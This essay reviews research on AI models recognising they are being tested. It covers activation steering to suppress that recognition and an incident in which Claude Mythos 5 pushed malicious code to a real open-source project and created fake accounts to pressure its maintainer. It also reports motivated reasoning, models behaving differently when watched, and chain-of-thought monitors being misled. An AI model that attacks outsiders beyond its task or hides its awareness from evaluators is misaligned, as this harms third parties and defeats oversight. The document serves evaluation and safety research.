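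*White-Box Interpretability*, a page of unofficial notes on that card, describes a sparse autoencoder that Anthropic trained on activations from about two thirds of the way through the network. Its features included "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". According to *Section 4b* of the same notes, an automated system sampled transcripts from the later stages of training. It selected those in which features for concepts such as deception or distress were active at the 99th percentile, then grouped them and filtered for worrying behaviour.

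This way, researchers can find episodes they would never have reached by reading transcripts in order. But they have to choose the concepts beforehand. A percentile cut-off also flags some episodes however well the model behaves, so someone still has to judge what was flagged.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview mentioned in its chain of thought that it might be in a test at a rate of 0.8%. Using probes and a tool that turns activations into words, Anthropic found unspoken evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, about eight times as high. An outsider who could read the chain of thought would have seen only the stated awareness, and one with only a chat window would have seen neither kind.

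These percentages depend a lot on the method. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests. It did so most often in scenarios about resisting shutdown or working with great autonomy, where a false result would matter most. Apollo Research also cites 16%, from natural language autoencoders, for awareness of being tested that the model never put into words. The figures probably cover different conversations, and considering a possibility is weaker than concluding that it is true. Nobody has a confirmed list of when a model recognised a test, so nobody can check which method is most accurate.

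Outsiders have also compared how often a model can recognise a test with how often it mentions that it is being tested. O'Brien quotes results that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) contributed to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Reading the chain of thought therefore became a worse way to detect test awareness even as that awareness grew.

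Anthropic nevertheless concluded in April 2026 that Mythos Preview "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk", according to a post on Redwood Research's blog. The company argued that its assessment would probably have detected a model that consistently pursued goals of its own. That is a claim about the assessment's sensitivity, which auditing games can test only for the kinds of fault that somebody thinks to plant.

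### Suppressing the representation of a test

Finding that a model recognises tests doesn't show that it behaves differently because of this. To find out, researchers can suppress the recognition and see what changes. The general method has five steps:

1. Write pairs of prompts that are as alike as possible, except that one looks like a test and the other like real use.
2. Record the model's activations on both sets at a chosen layer and subtract one average from the other. This gives a direction, *v* = average(test) − average(real use).
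3. Check on new prompts that activations point further along *v* when the prompt looks like a test.
4. Rerun the alignment tests while steering the model away from *v*, so that its activations *a* become *a* − *αv*.
5. Compare the rate of misbehaviour with the ordinary rate, and with the rate after subtracting random directions of the same length.

Random directions serve as a control, because almost any disturbance can make a model behave oddly. If misbehaviour rises when researchers subtract *v* but not when they subtract random directions, the model's recognition of the test was probably suppressing the misbehaviour.

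The reliability of the result depends on how well the researchers chose the direction *v*. Prompts that look like tests are often more artificial or dramatic than real ones, so *v* may partly represent fiction or drama. If subtracting *v* doesn't change the model's behavior, either the model behaves the same in tests as elsewhere, or *v* is the wrong direction.

Anthropic suppressed representations of evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and Apollo Research reports that some forms of misaligned behaviour then increased. An outside tester who could not suppress these representations would have recorded the lower rate and had no way of knowing that it depended partly on the model recognising the test.

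The clearest numbers come from a version of the experiment that edited the model's chain of thought rather than its activations, as Nanda had suggested doing with models generally. Apollo Research ran it on OpenAI's o3 in a project with OpenAI. When it removed reasoning about being in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When it inserted such reasoning in another comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. A tester who relied on the 13.2% figure would have understated by almost half how often o3 takes covert actions when it isn't reasoning about being tested.

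Editing a chain of thought requires more than black-box access, but it doesn't require interpreting activations. It works only on awareness that the model writes down. For unwritten awareness, which seems to be more common in Mythos Preview, researchers need the activations.

### Should outside evaluators get these tools?

Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators need more than black-box access, because they now have to assume that a model's awareness of being tested affects any black-box result. It asks companies to give evaluators at least the raw chain of thought, activations, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and permission to fine-tune. If a company has built a way to suppress test awareness, Apollo says outside evaluators should be able to use it too. More generally, it says companies should give outsiders access equivalent to what they relied on in their own tests,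 or show why outsiders don't need it.

The request for equal access seems hard to refuse when a company cites internal evidence in a system card. Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Mythos Preview without Anthropic's cooperation, so readers have to accept the size of the effect and the choice of direction on trust. Researchers can study related questions on open-weight models. Santos-Grueiro, for example, could tell from models' activations whether they were being tested, and Bazzani and Mossing tried natural language autoencoders on Qwen3-8B. Such work can show whether a method is sound, but it can't confirm what Anthropic found in Claude.

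Santos-Grueiro trained models until a probe could no longer read the signal in their activations. This weakens Apollo Research's claim that activations provide a signal that is harder to suppress through training than a model's outputs. The claim may be true today, when developers mostly train on outputs. But a developer who used probes during training could suppress the signal by accident, and evaluators with full access to activations might then find nothing.

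### Claude Mythos 5 and the open-source project

When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model was roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 in behavioural tests. On 25 June, Anthropic changed the alignment risk in the system card's summary from "low" to "very low" to match the body.

A month later, Mythos 5 attacked real targets during a routine test of hacking ability, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the test, AI agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. It had left internet access on and had the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks switched off, so that it could measure the models' full ability. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5.

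In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI (2026) says the incident caused no real-world harm. Some runs had faulty instructions that seemed to leave no permitted solution, but Mythos 5 also broke the rules in runs where it had what it needed.

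The institute had earlier tested four advanced models for a different kind of misbehaviour, sabotaging safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found no confirmed cases, though they named evaluation awareness as a limitation.

During the attack, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a simulated "persona". If the evidence available to the model supported that description, the main fault lay in the test's design. The institute and Anthropic each investigated and published their findings on 23 October.

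### What the institute learned from replays

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the incident from just before the model submitted the code. On long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that. The researchers edited this summary to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They either let the model continue, with simulated responses and no internet connection, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

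After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it continued the task, it still attacked in all 25 runs, even after 16 edits. When the researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. This mismatch between their answers and actions depended partly on the question, and was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5, when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

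Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a project file meant for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers have such files. In 34%, it argued that the exercise must be solvable, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution. Every clearly invalid argument favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning". It was more common in Mythos 5 than in less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain it.

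They also ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios with similar temptations.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
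| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 sometimes developed and tested attacks on outsiders, but Opus 5.5 did not. GPT-5.5's written reasoning also suggests it might deliver such attacks if doing so were easier. A tester who counted only attempts to deliver malicious code would miss this and rate the two models equally safe. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because most of its runs reached the limit on how much text it can process before they were due to end.

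The institute based these findings on the models' actions, chains of thought and answers to questions. The developers let it read the full reasoning, so it saw much more than customers do. But Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning and answers come from the models under investigation and that it is unclear how to verify them. They changed the evidence and observed how the model behaved, which showed that its stated belief did not control its behaviour, but they couldn't show what did.

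### What Anthropic's access added

Anthropic had more information to work with. Its *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered the worst of these about as serious as an earlier case, in which Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public registry. The institute and Anthropic shared transcripts and discussed their findings, so their inquiries were not fully separate.

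Anthropic had investigated the earlier case and three other incidents in September, and that investigation did use the model's internals. In July, it had described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that the internet it had reached was simulated. After the September investigation, it withdrew that account and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs from Claude's statements alone.

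Most of the evidence for the change came from experiments that an outsider with the transcripts could have run if the company had let them restart the model partway through a transcript. Anthropic edited the evidence in front of Mythos 5, much as the institute did, and found that the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed fresh copies of the model single pieces of that evidence without the preceding context. The copies were much more likely than the original to conclude that the system was real, so something about the task had biased the original's reading. Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

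Interpretability contributed little. Anthropic says its analyses "weakly suggested" that the model's statements were sometimes inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than that state. This fits the other evidence but would not have been enough by itself. Anthropic's audit before release had also given no warning of misalignment this severe. The company had never tested the model on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real.

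The case also shows a weakness in the outside method that Nanda thought most promising. Anthropic tried new monitors that read a model's chain of thought for signs of sabotage or recklessness, but they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing was real. A reliable internal sign that the model had registered evidence that the system was real would be very useful here, but the weak signal Anthropic found is far from reliable.

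Neither organisation found the cause. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they had little information about the training. Anthropic could examine the training and found no single root cause. Biased reasoning appeared in training transcripts but did not become more common as training went on, which is some evidence against the simplest version of the institute's theory. Adding more alignment training reduced the biased reasoning.

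### Why do the newer models behave better?

XenoSpectrum notes that the two organisations disagree about the improvement since Mythos 5. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed. The institute can't rule out that the newer models were careful because they recognised an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in such a test in only 2% of its runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. Opus 5.5 made no attacks in 300 runs, which would put its attack rate below about 1% if the runs were independent, but only in situations that look to it like these.

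Rates of harmful behavior also vary with the test. In Anthropic's replication of the earlier incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. In the institute's new scenarios, the two newer models tried to deliver malicious code in at most 1% of runs.

Researchers could help settle the disagreement by suppressing Opus 5.5's internal representation of being tested and rerunning the 100 scenarios. If attacks became common, the institute's explanation would look right. But researchers would first have to separate two suspicions inside the model. A model that suspects someone is testing its conduct will probably attack less, while one that suspects only that its targets are simulated may attack more, as Mythos 5 seems to have done. Suppressing both suspicions together could therefore raise or lower the attack rate.
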